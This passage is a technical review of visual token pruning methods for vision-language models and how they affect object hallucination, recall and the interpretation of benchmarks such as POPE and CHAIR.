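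Scores decline similarly for LLaVA-NeXT, which uses up to 2,880 visual tokens. Pruning to 320 tokens with FastV lowered the score from 86.3 to 71.7 on the 7B model in tests by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, and from 85.3 to 63.6 on the 13B model in *Who Speaks for the Pruned?* (2026). With 640 tokens, some coverage- and diversity-based selectors in the second paper scored higher than the unpruned model, up to 87.5. By the same arithmetic, a higher score doesn't show that the model hallucinated less, because it may only have denied fewer objects that were present.

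### Do language priors take over?

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain the drop differently in *Evading Visual Aphasia*. They argue that FastV discards tokens the model needs in later layers, so the model relies on language priors, meaning expectations about which things usually appear together. For example, a model that has lost the tokens around a dining table would say there are chairs because tables usually have chairs. They call this visual aphasia and propose a token selector, COAST, to prevent it.

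Their evidence that early pruning discards useful tokens is reasonable. They ran the unpruned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 samples from seven tests and followed the tokens that FastV would have dropped at the second layer. With a budget of 128 tokens, up to 13.5 percent of the dropped tokens, or about 60 per image, later rose into the top 128 by attention. This agrees with Neo and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-1.5 retrieves information about objects in its middle to late layers. But high attention doesn't prove that a token matters, and 13.5 percent is below the 22 percent that a random ranking at the second layer would give.

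The claim about hallucination has weaker support. Ma and colleagues base it on accuracy on the adversarial part of POPE, where the absent objects are ones that often appear together with something in the photo. FastV with 128 tokens lowered this accuracy from 85.13 to 76.70 percent, and they conclude that the model "defaults to language-prior hallucinations". But half of the adversarial questions are about present objects, and wrongly denying one of those lowers accuracy as much as wrongly affirming an absent one. If priors were to blame, accuracy should also fall more on the adversarial questions than on the others, but it doesn't seem to. It fell by 8.4 points here and by 9.2 points over all of POPE in the experiments of Tan and colleagues, although the two groups used different code.

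In their main results, Ma and colleagues report a POPE score of 93.78 for the unpruned LLaVA-1.5-7B and 96.62 for FastV with 128 tokens, so the score rises with pruning. They don't name the measure, but the unpruned score matches precision, since an accuracy of 87.0 and an F1 of 85.9 imply a precision of 93.8 percent. The FastV score can't be accuracy averaged over the three sampling rules, because with 76.70 on the adversarial part, the other two parts would have to average 107 percent.

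If the column is precision, 6.2 percent of the unpruned model's "yes" answers were false, compared with 3.4 percent of the pruned model's. Together with the adversarial accuracy, this means that the pruned model found between 53 and 60 percent of the present objects, while the unpruned model found about 80 percent. On that reading, the pruned model said "no" more often and reported fewer absent objects. LLaVA-NeXT-7B shows the same pattern. When FastV kept about 22 percent of the tokens, the model's score in this column rose from 95.39 to 98.79, while its accuracy on GQA fell from 64.83 to 53.62 percent. Ma and colleagues also include this column in the average they use to rank the selectors, so FastV's average benefits from making the model less likely to say "yes".

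With 128 tokens, COAST reached 81.03 percent on the adversarial questions, 4.3 points more than FastV, probably because it removes fewer of the objects that the questions are about. Its score in the POPE column, 95.04, is lower than FastV's, as expected of a model that answers "yes" more often.

Some models may not deny the presence of a removed object. In tests by Li and colleagues, the original LLaVA answered "yes" to 99 percent of the adversarial questions with all of its tokens in place. Such a model would probably still answer "yes" after pruning, and the account of Ma and colleagues might then fit it. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, by contrast, tend to answer "no" when they detect no trace of the object.

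The form of the question also affects the answer. In one example from Ma and colleagues, a photo shows a camel in front of a café, and the question asks for the name on a small sign, which reads "Daily Grind". LLaVA-1.5 with FastV answered "The Camel Cafe", a name invented from the camel, whose tokens had survived pruning. The unpruned model also invented a name, "Caffe Vivo", so pruning changed the invention but did not cause it. However, the question presupposes that the café has a name, so "no" would not answer it. When Tan and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B for descriptions, which need not mention any particular object, the model mostly left out the removed objects.

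## Image descriptions written from pruned input

A model describing a photo doesn't have to mention every object in it. It can omit an object whose tokens were removed, and it can also name objects that aren't there. CHAIR counts only these false mentions, so its scores have to be read together with recall.

Baek et al. and Tan et al. both measured hallucination and recall in descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, and their results agree more than their conclusions do. Baek et al. conclude that diversity-based selectors increase hallucination and attention-ranked selectors reduce it. Tan et al. conclude that when pruning removes visual evidence, the description omits what it showed.

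### Hallucination and recall with 64 tokens

The table gives Baek and colleagues' results. FasterVLM keeps the tokens that get the most attention from the class token, the rule that Tan and colleagues call CLS attention. PruMerge+ and VisPruner also rely mainly on attention but add some varied tokens. FPSPruner chooses tokens much as DivPrune does.

| Selector, 64 tokens | Descriptions with a hallucinated object | Hallucinated share of mentions | Recall | Words |
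|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 51.0% | 13.9% | 78.7% | 101.4 |
| FasterVLM | 45.4% | 13.5% | 69.3% | 94.0 |
| PruMerge+ | 45.2% | 15.6% | 66.7% | 91.4 |
| VisPruner | 49.8% | 15.0% | 72.6% | 96.7 |
| DivPrune | 57.4% | 18.0% | 76.4% | 101.1 |
| FPSPruner | 58.6% | 18.6% | 76.0% | 100.5 |

DivPrune kept recall within 2.3 points of the unpruned model, but more of its descriptions contained a hallucinated object. FasterVLM had fewer such descriptions and lost 9.4 points of recall.

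The two hallucination measures give different results for the attention-ranked selectors. FasterVLM lowered the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object by 5.6 points, but the share of object mentions that were hallucinated by only 0.4 points. With PruMerge+, the first measure fell and the second rose. This can happen because a description with fewer objects has fewer chances to include a false one. If each mentioned object has a 15 percent chance of being invented, a description with five objects contains at least one invented object 56 percent of the time ($1-0.85^5$), and a description with four objects 48 percent of the time. Mentioning one fewer object therefore lowers the first measure by eight points, even though each mention is still as likely to be false.

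Some of these differences could also be due to chance. Every percentage in the first column is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 descriptions per selector. Two independent samples of that size can differ by about six points by chance, though the margin would be narrower if every selector was tested on the same photos. The gaps between the unpruned model and either FasterVLM or DivPrune are close to six points, while the 12-point gap between DivPrune and FasterVLM is well outside the margin.

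Doubling the budget to 128 tokens slightly raised DivPrune's share of descriptions with a hallucinated object, to 58.6 percent, which brought it no closer to the unpruned model. FasterVLM's share stayed at 45.8 percent, while its recall rose to 75.4 percent.

Baek and colleagues also compare the wording of two descriptions in an example. The description from DivPrune's tokens covers more of the scene and includes speculative phrases, while the one from FasterVLM's tokens stays with the main objects. CHAIR checks only object words, so it scores "possibly a spoon" and "a spoon" the same. Some of the extra hallucinations with DivPrune may therefore be objects that the model mentioned only as possibilities.

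### Effective rank and the mixing experiment

Baek and colleagues link hallucination to the diversity of the kept tokens, which they measure with the effective rank. They arrange the token vectors as the rows of a matrix $A$ and compute its singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is

$$\text{erank}(A)=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\Bigr),\qquad q_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

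If two directions matter equally, both $q_i$ are 0.5 and the effective rank is 2. If one has 90 percent of the total and the other has 10 percent, the effective rank is about 1.4. Sixty-four copies of the same vector have an effective rank of 1.

On POPE photos pruned to 64 tokens, the average effective rank of the tokens was 10.9 with PruMerge+, 14.4 with VisPruner and 21.8 with DivPrune. DivPrune also led to the most hallucination of the three. But greater diversity alone can't explain the extra hallucinations, because all 576 tokens of a POPE photo have an average effective rank of 106, and the unpruned model hallucinated less than it did with DivPrune.

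To test the effect more directly, Baek and colleagues kept the budget at 64 tokens and gradually replaced DivPrune's choices with highly attended tokens.

| Share chosen by attention | Descriptions with a hallucinated object | Hallucinated share of mentions | Recall | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 18.0% | 76.4% | 21.1 |
| 25% | 50.8% | 16.8% | 74.5% | 15.0 |
| 50% | 46.2% | 14.5% | 73.7% | 14.4 |
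| 75% | 45.2% | 14.1% | 70.5% | 13.6 |

Replacing more tokens reduced both hallucination and recall, but not in a fixed ratio. Replacing the first half lowered the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object by 11.2 points and recall by 2.7 points. Replacing another quarter lowered that share by only 1.0 point but reduced recall by 3.2 points. An even mix therefore avoided most of the extra hallucination, and its recall was 4.4 points higher than FasterVLM's.

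Most of the drop in effective rank came with the first quarter of replacements. But the hallucinated share of mentions fell most in the next step, from 16.8 to 14.5 percent, when the effective rank hardly changed. Something other than the number of independent directions must also affect hallucination.

Baek and colleagues' own selector, AgilePruner, adjusts the mix to each image. It goes through the tokens from most to least attended and keeps each one that it has not already discarded. After keeping a token, it discards all remaining candidates whose cosine distance to that token is below a threshold,

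$$\tau_i = i\times 0.01\times\frac{\text{erank of this image}}{\text{average erank}},$$

where $i$ is the token's place in the ranking, up to a fixed maximum. For an average image, the tenth token removes everything closer than 0.1. A complex image has a higher effective rank and so gets a higher threshold, which spreads the selection out. With 64 tokens, 52.2 percent of the descriptions had a hallucinated object and recall was 75.7 percent. This is better than DivPrune on hallucination and slightly worse on recall, while the even mix had less hallucination than AgilePruner and two points less recall.

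### Counting real and invented objects

Tan and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe the 500 POPE photos in detail. They report how many objects the model mentions, which percentages alone don't show. This table gives the number of hallucinated mentions, calculated by multiplying the total mentions by the hallucinated share.

| Selector | Real objects | Hallucinated objects | Hallucinated share | Recall |
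|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 1,660 | 545 | 24.7% | 76.6% |
| CDPruner, 64 tokens | 1,647 | 657 | 28.5% | 76.1% |
| DivPrune, 64 tokens | 1,608 | 586 | 26.7% | 74.3% |
| Coverage selection, 64 tokens | 1,568 | 571 | 26.7% | 72.3% |
| Random, 64 tokens | 1,409 | 537 | 27.6% | 65.0% |
| CLS attention, 64 tokens | 1,407 | 457 | 24.5% | 65.0% |
| VisionZip, 64 tokens | 1,395 | 438 | 23.9% | 64.4% |
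| FastV, 64 tokens | 1,112 | 346 | 23.7% | 51.3% |
| FastV, 128 tokens | 1,370 | 323 | 19.1% | 63.3% |

With FastV and 64 tokens, the model mentioned about 200 fewer invented objects and about 550 fewer real ones. These were drops of more than a third and a third respectively, so the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell by only one percentage point, and counting hallucinations alone would hide the loss of real content.

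With CDPruner, by contrast, the model mentioned about 100 more objects than without pruning, with 13 fewer real ones and 112 more invented ones. Yet CDPruner was also the most accurate selector on POPE's yes/no questions, scoring one point higher than the unpruned model. A good POPE score therefore does not guarantee that a model will invent fewer objects in a description.

Attention-ranked selection had similar results in both studies. Compared with the unpruned model, CLS attention lowered the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object by 6.5 percentage points in Tan and colleagues' test, and FasterVLM lowered it by 5.6 points in Baek and colleagues' test. The share of object mentions that were hallucinated barely changed in either study.

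The two studies agree less on DivPrune with 64 tokens. Baek and colleagues found that the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object rose by 6.4 points, while Tan and colleagues found almost no change, from 60.6 to 60.4 percent. With 128 tokens the results are closer, with an increase of 7.6 points in one study and 6.2 in the other. Both studies also found that a larger share of object mentions were hallucinated with DivPrune at both token counts, so it is fairly certain that DivPrune increases hallucination, but unclear by how much.

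### Why the two baselines differ

Baek and colleagues report that 13.9 percent of the unpruned model's object mentions are hallucinations, and Tan and colleagues report 24.7 percent. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in how they count an object that a description names more than once.

Tan and colleagues appear to count each object once per description. If so, dividing their number of real mentions by recall should give the number of objects recorded for the photos, and the result is about 2,166 for every selector and budget. If repeats were counted, this figure would vary with how often objects were repeated in the descriptions.

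CHAIR as originally defined counts every mention of an object, including repeats. Suppose a description mentions a real sofa three times, a real cat twice, a real lamp once, and a nonexistent remote control once. The error rate is 14 percent if every mention counts (one of seven), but 25 percent if each object counts only once (one of four). Descriptions tend to repeat the main objects in a photo, which are usually real, so counting repeats makes the model look more accurate.

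Baek and colleagues' figures are consistent with counting repeated mentions of the same object. In Tan and colleagues' test, the unpruned model's descriptions that contained any hallucination had 1.8 invented objects on average. If that average also held in Baek and colleagues' test, where 13.9 percent of object mentions were hallucinated, descriptions there would average about 6.6 mentions. Tan and colleagues counted 4.4 distinct objects per description, and recall was similar in the two studies, so repeats could easily account for the difference.

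How repeats are counted can't fully explain the difference between the two studies. The share of descriptions with at least one hallucination does not depend on repeats, and it still differed, at 51.0 percent in one study and 60.6 percent in the other. Different photos or a different prompt could account for that.

### Are the attended tokens more reliable, or does the model just say less?

Baek and colleagues explain the lower hallucination with attention-ranked selectors by arguing that highly attended tokens concentrate the important visual information, so the model can describe it reliably. A simpler explanation is that the model receives less of the image, so it mentions fewer objects and makes fewer mistakes.

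In Tan and colleagues' test with 64 tokens, random selection had the same recall as CLS attention. The model mentioned 1,409 real objects in one case and 1,407 in the other, but it invented 537 objects with random tokens and 457 with tokens chosen by CLS attention. With 128 tokens, CLS attention gave slightly more real objects and about 55 fewer invented ones. Random selection also left out 251 of the real objects that the unpruned model mentioned, yet the number of invented objects barely fell, so mentioning fewer real objects does not by itself stop the model from inventing others.

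Baek and colleagues' results are consistent with this. FasterVLM with 128 tokens had a recall of 75.4 percent, only one point below DivPrune with 64, and its share of descriptions with a hallucinated object was 11.6 points lower. The comparison isn't entirely fair because FasterVLM had twice as many tokens, but DivPrune hallucinated no less with 128.

The choice of tokens affects how accurate the descriptions are, but keeping the attended tokens did not make the model more reliable than it was without pruning. With CLS attention, about one in four of the objects mentioned was not in the image, the same share as for the unpruned model. Random and diversity-based selection raised this share by two to four points.

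FastV with 128 tokens is the exception, with a hallucinated share of 19.1 percent against the unpruned model's 24.7 percent. Token quality does not easily explain this, since FastV's ranking depends heavily on a token's position in the image and did worse than random choice on POPE. With 64 tokens, the model named 258 fewer real objects than with 128 but 23 more false ones, so the low share at 128 tokens is not part of a steady decline toward naming no objects at all.

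One possible explanation is that attended tokens tend to lie next to each other. A cluster of neighbouring patches may show most of a dog, while tokens spread over the whole image may show one patch each of a dog, a curtain and a table leg. A single patch can be enough to detect an object but not to identify it, so the model may name whatever usually appears in such a scene. This would explain why the model hallucinates less without pruning than with DivPrune despite having more diverse tokens, since it also has the patches in between. It might explain FastV's results too, because a ranking driven by position also favours neighbouring tokens. Neither study tested this. A test could keep the number of tokens and the objects they touch the same, and vary only how many patches of each object survive.

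FasterVLM's descriptions were about seven words shorter than the unpruned model's, which may explain part of its result. Length can't explain the result for DivPrune, because its descriptions were as long as the unpruned model's and had more hallucinations.

Tan and colleagues also measured the model's confidence in each object it mentioned, using the probability of the first token of the word. The calibration error was 0.270 for FastV with 128 tokens, which had the fewest false mentions, and 0.198 for CDPruner with 64, which had the most. The error is larger where the model is more accurate because these probabilities are low. A description can continue in many ways, so even a correct word may have a modest probability. If the model is underconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy minus the calibration error. This average is between 0.51 and 0.54 in both of these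 runs and for the unpruned model, so it hardly changes even though the share of false mentions ranges from 19 to 28 percent.

### No study traces an invented object to a removed region

These results don't show that any particular invented object replaced a particular removed one. The model invented 545 objects even without pruning. Most of the 657 it invented with CDPruner may be the same objects, or many may be new ones that replaced some of the original 545. The published totals don't show which is true, either for CDPruner or for the 346 objects invented with FastV.

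Many invented objects may have little to do with the image. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) measured how much each object word depended on the image in 5,000 descriptions of COCO photos that Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote without pruning. Words for invented objects depended on it significantly less than words for real ones. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) found that the image hardly affected most words for invented objects, which often named things that commonly appear with something in the photo. However, the image also hardly affected most words for real objects. A model may correctly name a chair next to a table mainly because chairs and tables often appear together, so weak dependence on the image is not enough to identify an invented object.

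Other hallucinations come from parts of the image that the model does receive. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) looked for the image regions that trigger a hallucination on RePOPE, a relabelled version of POPE, then deleted them step by step until the false answer disappeared. In such cases, removing part of the image improves the answer, and *PruneHal* (2025) and similar methods prune tokens for this purpose. Pruning can therefore remove some hallucinations while causing others, and a total count of hallucinations shows only the net effect.

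Tracing an invented object to a removed region would require the opposite experiment. Researchers could choose an object that appears only in the pruned model's description, restore the discarded tokens one region at a time, and see when the object disappears. Tan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with yes/no questions, restoring up to eight object tokens. A control would have to restore the same number of tokens from elsewhere, since any change to the input can alter the rest of a long description.

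It would also help to know what the model guesses from the scene alone. To test whether a model would report a missing object from its context, Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed one object from each COCO photo and filled in the background. If a model reports a sink in a kitchen with no sink, its report of a sink after pruning is weak evidence about what the remaining tokens contain. Combining these images with pruning would distinguish guesses based on context from guesses based on a few leftover patches.

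### The needed evidence can shift as the text is generated

A selector usually chooses which image tokens to keep before the model writes the first word. A description may start with a person in the foreground and end with the clock on the wall behind, but the selector may already have discarded the clock's tokens. The closest evidence on such shifts of focus comes from maths problems with diagrams, which *Why and When Visual Token Pruning Fails?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied with Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-8B.

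They recorded how the model distributed its attention over the visual tokens just before it began to answer, and compared this with the distribution at each later step using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two distributions have the same shape. They counted a shift whenever the similarity fell below 0.7. Answers to ScienceQA questions mostly had no shift or very few, while solutions to maths problems often had two or more. Length did not explain the difference, because even the shortest solutions had more shifts than the longest ScienceQA answers.

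Kim and colleagues then took the problems that the unpruned model had solved and checked how many it still solved with FastV. The more shifts there were, the fewer it solved. This alone doesn't prove that the shifts cause the failures, because harder problems probably have both more shifts and more errors.

A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers held the discarded tokens in reserve. Whenever similarity dropped while the model was writing, they added the tokens that now received the most attention to the kept set for the next 20 steps. As a control, they did this equally often but at random moments. The table gives accuracy on MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, when FastV kept a third of the tokens.

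| Tokens available | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.3% | 42.0% |
| FastV | 32.2% | 21.6% |
| FastV, tokens restored at random moments | 37.7% | 31.1% |
| FastV, tokens restored after a shift | 52.5% | 40.2% |

Restoring tokens at the right moment recovered about 70 percent of the accuracy lost to pruning on Qwen3-VL-4B and about 90 percent on InternVL3.5-8B. While the extra tokens were available, the model kept only 38 percent of all tokens on average, up from 33. Much of the loss therefore came from discarding evidence that the model needed later in its answer. DivPrune, which selects varied tokens at the start, did not avoid the problem. With a third of the tokens, it kept 55 percent of Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on average over five reasoning tests, about the same as FastV.

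The effect of pruning on solution length depends on the model. On MathVerse, Qwen3-VL-4B's solutions grew from about 2,420 to 2,930 text tokens with FastV and returned to 2,410 when the missing visual tokens were restored. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model does less unnecessary reasoning when it has the right evidence. InternVL3.5-8B's solutions, however, became shorter with FastV.

It is an open question whether descriptions shift between parts of an image as often as maths solutions do. A description does move from one part to another, although it has no chain of reasoning in which one misread number makes everything after it wrong. If a selector has discarded the tokens for the next part, the model has to leave that part out or guess. Restoring tokens during a description would show which of these errors restoration prevents.

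### Descriptions of charts and documents

COCO photos and CHAIR cover only everyday objects. A description of a chart can include every object and still get all the numbers wrong. In *How Much Can We Prune?*, Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma 4 E4B describe 900 images, including charts, infographics and scanned documents. They used two prompts, telling the model in one not to invent unreadable text or missing details, and in the other to mark uncertainty instead of guessing. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, compared the descriptions with the image and scored them from 0 to 5.

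They mainly wanted to find out how much of the damage a better selection of tokens could avoid. They searched for a good set by adding one token at a time, each time choosing the one that most raised the model's probability of correctly answering a sample of questions about the image. This takes about half an hour per image on a high-end GPU, so it is useful for comparison but too slow for practical use. On Qwen3-VL-4B, descriptions from these sets scored an average of 0.61 points higher than descriptions from FLoC, a form of coverage selection and the best of the ordinary selectors. The advantage was about one point on documents and infographics. Much of the damage therefore comes from the choice of tokens rather than the number kept.

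The overall score combines omissions with inventions, but the printed examples show what the errors look like. Cho and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the advantage of their search, so the examples don't show how common such errors are. In one, Qwen3-VL-4B was given 98 tokens chosen by DivPrune and described a bar chart of company revenues. It gave three companies a revenue of 3 million dollars each and added that their bars were equally long, which makes the invented figure look checked against the chart. With all tokens, it gave one of the three, Beacon Partners, about 61 million.

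In another example, the model described a page of company accounts from tokens chosen by FLoC. It read the figure 80.76 correctly but assigned it to accrued interest instead of unpaid dividends. Both the figure and accrued interest appear on the page, so searching the document for the number would not reveal the mistake.

A description can also deny that the image contains something it does contain. An infographic about COVID-19 gives the chance of infection as 16.0 percent without eye protection and 5.5 percent with it. Given 94 tokens chosen by FLoC, Qwen3-VL-4B wrote that the infographic gave no numerical value for eye protection. When asked to choose among three figures for the chance without eye protection, it picked 16.0 percent using the same 94 tokens. The number may have survived pruning and the model didn't use it in the description, or the model may have guessed. A reader would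 take the denial as a fact about the infographic, although the prompt had asked the model to separate uncertain interpretations from clear observations.

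## Methods that prune visual tokens to reduce hallucination

In 2025, several papers on faster inference reported that a pruned model sometimes answered better than the same model with all its visual tokens. Other researchers prune specifically to reduce hallucination, even when this saves little or no time. They suggest that some visual tokens may mislead the model about what the picture shows (distractors), or that the many unimportant tokens may draw attention away from the few important ones (attention dilution).

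A hallucination score can also improve because the model answers "no" more often or describes less of the image. Recall is therefore needed to judge whether these methods make a model more accurate, but few of the papers report it.

### Pruned models that beat the unpruned one

Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Looking for "Important Tokens" in Multimodal Language Models*, introduced DART, a diversity-based selector that picks a few pivot tokens (eight in the main experiments) and keeps the tokens least similar to them. Pruning LLaVA-1.5-7B after the second layer lowered its F1 on POPE from 85.9 to 82.8 with 192 tokens kept and to 73.9 with 64. Pruning at layer 10, 15 or 20 instead raised the score above the unpruned model's. The researchers suggest that removing duplicate tokens may reduce hallucination.

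This is less convincing because, in the same experiment, dropping every visual token at layer 15 or 20 lowered performance by only 0.1 to 1.6 percent. Wen and colleagues infer that the model underuses the image. It is at least as likely that the text tokens have already absorbed most of the visual information they need by those layers, so the choice of which visual tokens to remove hardly matters. The higher POPE score may also only mean that the model wrongly answered "no" less often about objects that were present.

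The evidence from FlowCut is weaker. This selector removes tokens step by step inside the image encoder and scores them by several criteria, including attention. *FlowCut* (Tong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pruned model answered more accurately than the unpruned one "in some cases" and leaves the reason to future work. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 86.1 with 192 tokens and 85.9 without pruning, a difference too small to mean much on 9,000 questions. With 64 tokens it scored 80.2. Qwen2-VL-7B showed no gain, and removing two thirds of the tokens lowered its score from 87.2 to 86.0.

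In *STAR*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked visual tokens by class-token attention and removed between 10 and 95 percent of them before they reached the language model. Removing a small share often improved performance, but removing a large share sharply reduced it. They attribute the improvement to the removal of redundant or overly fine detail that would distract the language model, and the decline to the loss of evidence.

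This holds only when pruning is very light. Removing half of the tokens with the same ranking rule lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score from 79.8 to 78.8. The pruned model beat the unpruned one on only one of seven tests, by 0.3 points.

STAR, Guo and colleagues' selector, removes 10 percent of the visual tokens before the language model and most of the rest at layer 14. With 29 tokens left after that layer, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 79.8 on POPE, the same as without pruning. This budget isn't comparable with the 64-token budgets of FastV or DivPrune, because the first 14 layers still process nine tenths of the visual tokens. STAR needs about 51 percent of the unpruned model's computation, whereas keeping 29 tokens from the start needs 17 percent. The result is good evidence that LLaVA-1.5 can do without most visual tokens in its later layers, but little evidence of what happens when they are missing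 from the start.

### PruneHal: pruning while the model writes

*PruneHal* starts from a link between hallucination and low attention to the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B described 500 COCO photos, and 223 of the descriptions contained a hallucinated object. In those 223, attention to visual tokens was usually lower when the model wrote the hallucinated word than its average over the whole description. This was true in early, middle and late layers.

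Position in the text may explain much of this. *PruneHal* also shows that attention to visual tokens declines as the description gets longer. This happens because each new word takes a share of the attention. Hallucinations are most likely near the end of a description, according to *CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026). Late words would then have less visual attention and more errors, even if neither caused the other. Comparing hallucinated words with the names of real objects mentioned equally late would separate the effect of attention from that of position, but *PruneHal* compares them only with the average over the whole description.

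In a small intervention, the researchers doubled the attention to all visual tokens just before a hallucinated word. In one example, the model then wrote "window" instead of "bed". This suggests that attention to visual tokens can affect hallucination, although the evidence comes from selected examples. The researchers did not adopt the intervention as a method because simply amplifying visual attention leads to uninformative descriptions.

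#### What pruning does to attention

The attention weights that a token gives to all others add up to one. If a set $R$ of tokens disappears and nothing else in the layer changes, the weight $a_i$ of a remaining token becomes

$$a_i'=\frac{a_i}{1-\sum_{j\in R}a_j}.$$

Suppose the 576 visual tokens together receive 20 percent of the attention in some layer and the text receives 80 percent. A selector keeps the 230 most attended visual tokens, which account for 15 of those 20 points. Renormalizing after pruning divides every remaining weight by 0.95, so the kept visual tokens now receive 15.8 percent and the text 84.2 percent. Each remaining token, visual or text, receives about 5 percent more attention than before, but the image as a whole receives less.

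The average attention per visual token still almost doubles, from 0.035 to 0.069 percent, mainly because pruning removes the tokens with little attention from the average. *PruneHal* plots this average and interprets its rise as a sign that the model focuses more on the image. By the arithmetic above, the average would rise even if the model relied on the image less, so the plots can't confirm the dilution explanation. They don't refute it either, because the inputs to later layers also change and those layers could behave differently.

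#### What leaves the cache, and when

As a model writes, it stores a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token in each layer, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. PruneHal deletes visual tokens from this store, which is called the key-value cache.

1. The model processes the complete image and prompt and produces its first output token. PruneHal records the average attention per visual token in each layer.
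2. At the second output token, each layer keeps the share $r$ of its visual tokens with the most attention and deletes the rest.
3. From then on, PruneHal compares the current average with the recorded one. When it has fallen below $\sqrt{r}$ times the recorded value in at least half of the layers, each layer again keeps only the share $r$ of what it has left.
4. PruneHal updates the recorded values after each deletion and stops after $t$ deletions.

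For LLaVA-1.5, $r$ is 0.4 and $t$ is 3, so the number of visual tokens in each layer falls from 576 to about 230, then 92, then 37. Qwen-VL-7B uses much milder settings and loses at most about a third of its tokens. The method selects tokens separately in each layer, so a patch can be kept in one layer and removed in another.

PruneHal's first step uses the whole image, so the prompt's text tokens can pick up information from patches that are deleted later. FastV, by contrast, removes tokens before they reach the third layer. Because PruneHal starts pruning only after the first step, it cannot change a one-word answer, so POPE is not useful for testing it.

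#### Results by model

The table gives results for greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token. AMBER is a second set of 1,004 images with its own object annotations. Each cell gives the unpruned model's result first and PruneHal's second.

| Model | COCO: descriptions with a hallucinated object | COCO: hallucinated share of mentions | AMBER: descriptions with a hallucination |
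|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 44.6 → 35.2% | 12.5 → 10.0% | 30.6 → 26.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44.2 → 34.6% | 12.1 → 9.4% | 29.3 → 28.0% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 60.0 → 52.8% | 24.2 → 23.3% | 60.5 → 58.6% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 53.6 → 52.4% | 14.7 → 13.5% | 52.5 → 50.8% |

Every result improved. Each run used 500 COCO descriptions, so the gains of more than nine points on the two LLaVA models are probably real, but the 1.2-point gain on Qwen-VL-7B could be due to chance. On AMBER, the gains are smaller for every model except Qwen-VL-7B.

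In *PruneHal*, the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell by about a fifth on the LLaVA models. Mentioning fewer objects at the same error rate wouldn't lower this share, but ending descriptions earlier could, since the objects mentioned last are the least reliable. *PruneHal* doesn't report recall or description length, which would show whether the descriptions ended earlier. It uses AMBER's three hallucination scores but not its score for how much of the image a description covers.

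GPT-4V rated the descriptions from 1 to 10. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correctness rating rose from 6.04 to 6.98, while the detail rating barely changed, from 6.76 to 6.73. This is some evidence against a large loss of content, though weaker evidence than an object count would be. GPT-4V was also told not to count hallucinated details as necessary ones, so the detail rating is a poor measure of length.

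In two of the published examples from LLaVA-1.5-7B, PruneHal seems to improve one description by making it say less and the other by correcting it. In the first, the unpruned model described a woman on a motorcycle in 90 words and mentioned a car and a handbag. With PruneHal, it wrote 60 words and mentioned neither. In the second, which shows a woman standing by a street clock, PruneHal removed a truck from the description but kept the parked cars and a second person, and the text shrank only from 77 to 72 words.

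#### Which tokens go, and how fast

Gradual pruning worked better than pruning all at once. When the researchers cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens to 6.4 percent in a single step, at the second output token, 37.2 percent of the descriptions contained a hallucinated object. The detail rating fell to 6.36, and the score on MM-Vet, a general test of open-ended answers, fell from 28.3 to 26.2. With gradual pruning to the same lower limit, 35.2 percent of the descriptions contained a hallucinated object, the detail rating stayed at 6.73, and the MM-Vet score was 29.4. Pruning to 6.4 percent at once removes evidence that the model still needs for the rest of the description. Gradual pruning keeps more of that evidence available for longer, although a removed token can't return when the description reaches its part of the image.

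In a further test, the researchers kept the least attended tokens instead of the most attended. With greedy decoding, 17.3 percent of mentions were hallucinated, compared with 12.5 percent for the unpruned model. With nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the more likely next tokens, the figures were 29.6 and 15.3 percent. Whether pruning reduces hallucination therefore depends on whether the remaining tokens contain the evidence, not just on how many tokens remain.

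### SeeMe: pruning in the middle layers

*SeeMe* (2026) builds on the explanation that irrelevant or noisy visual tokens distract and mislead the language model. It first tests where to prune by removing 50, 75, 90 or 95 percent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens at one layer from 10 to 17, using the text's attention to choose which tokens to keep. It measures performance on the perception part of MME, which has a maximum score of 2,000 points. MME asks two yes/no questions with opposite answers about each image.

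The unpruned model scored 1,492. Pruning at layers 12 to 14 consistently raised the score, while pruning earlier or later did so less reliably. At layer 10, the score was 1,496 with half the tokens left but only 1,325 with 5 percent left. These results fit the findings from DART and STAR that the middle layers tolerate pruning better than the early ones.

*SeeMe* describes the gains as a reduction in hallucination, but MME's perception score is too broad to show that. It also covers skills such as counting, judging positions and reading text, and wrong denials count as errors, as they do in POPE.

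#### Removing tokens and putting information back

Because heavy pruning loses information, SeeMe adds some back. It works in three stages, here with the settings for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

First, at layer 14, it keeps the 5 percent of visual tokens that receive the most attention from the text, which is about 28 tokens. Second, it returns to the visual tokens as they were before the first layer and blends each one, $x_i$, with its two most similar neighbours, one at a time:

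$$\hat{x}=\alpha x_i+(1-\alpha)x_j,\qquad \alpha=\frac{s_{ij}}{1+s_{ij}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two tokens. This gives 1,152 blended tokens. Third, it adds the 54 blended tokens that receive the most attention from the text. The later layers therefore work with about 82 visual tokens.

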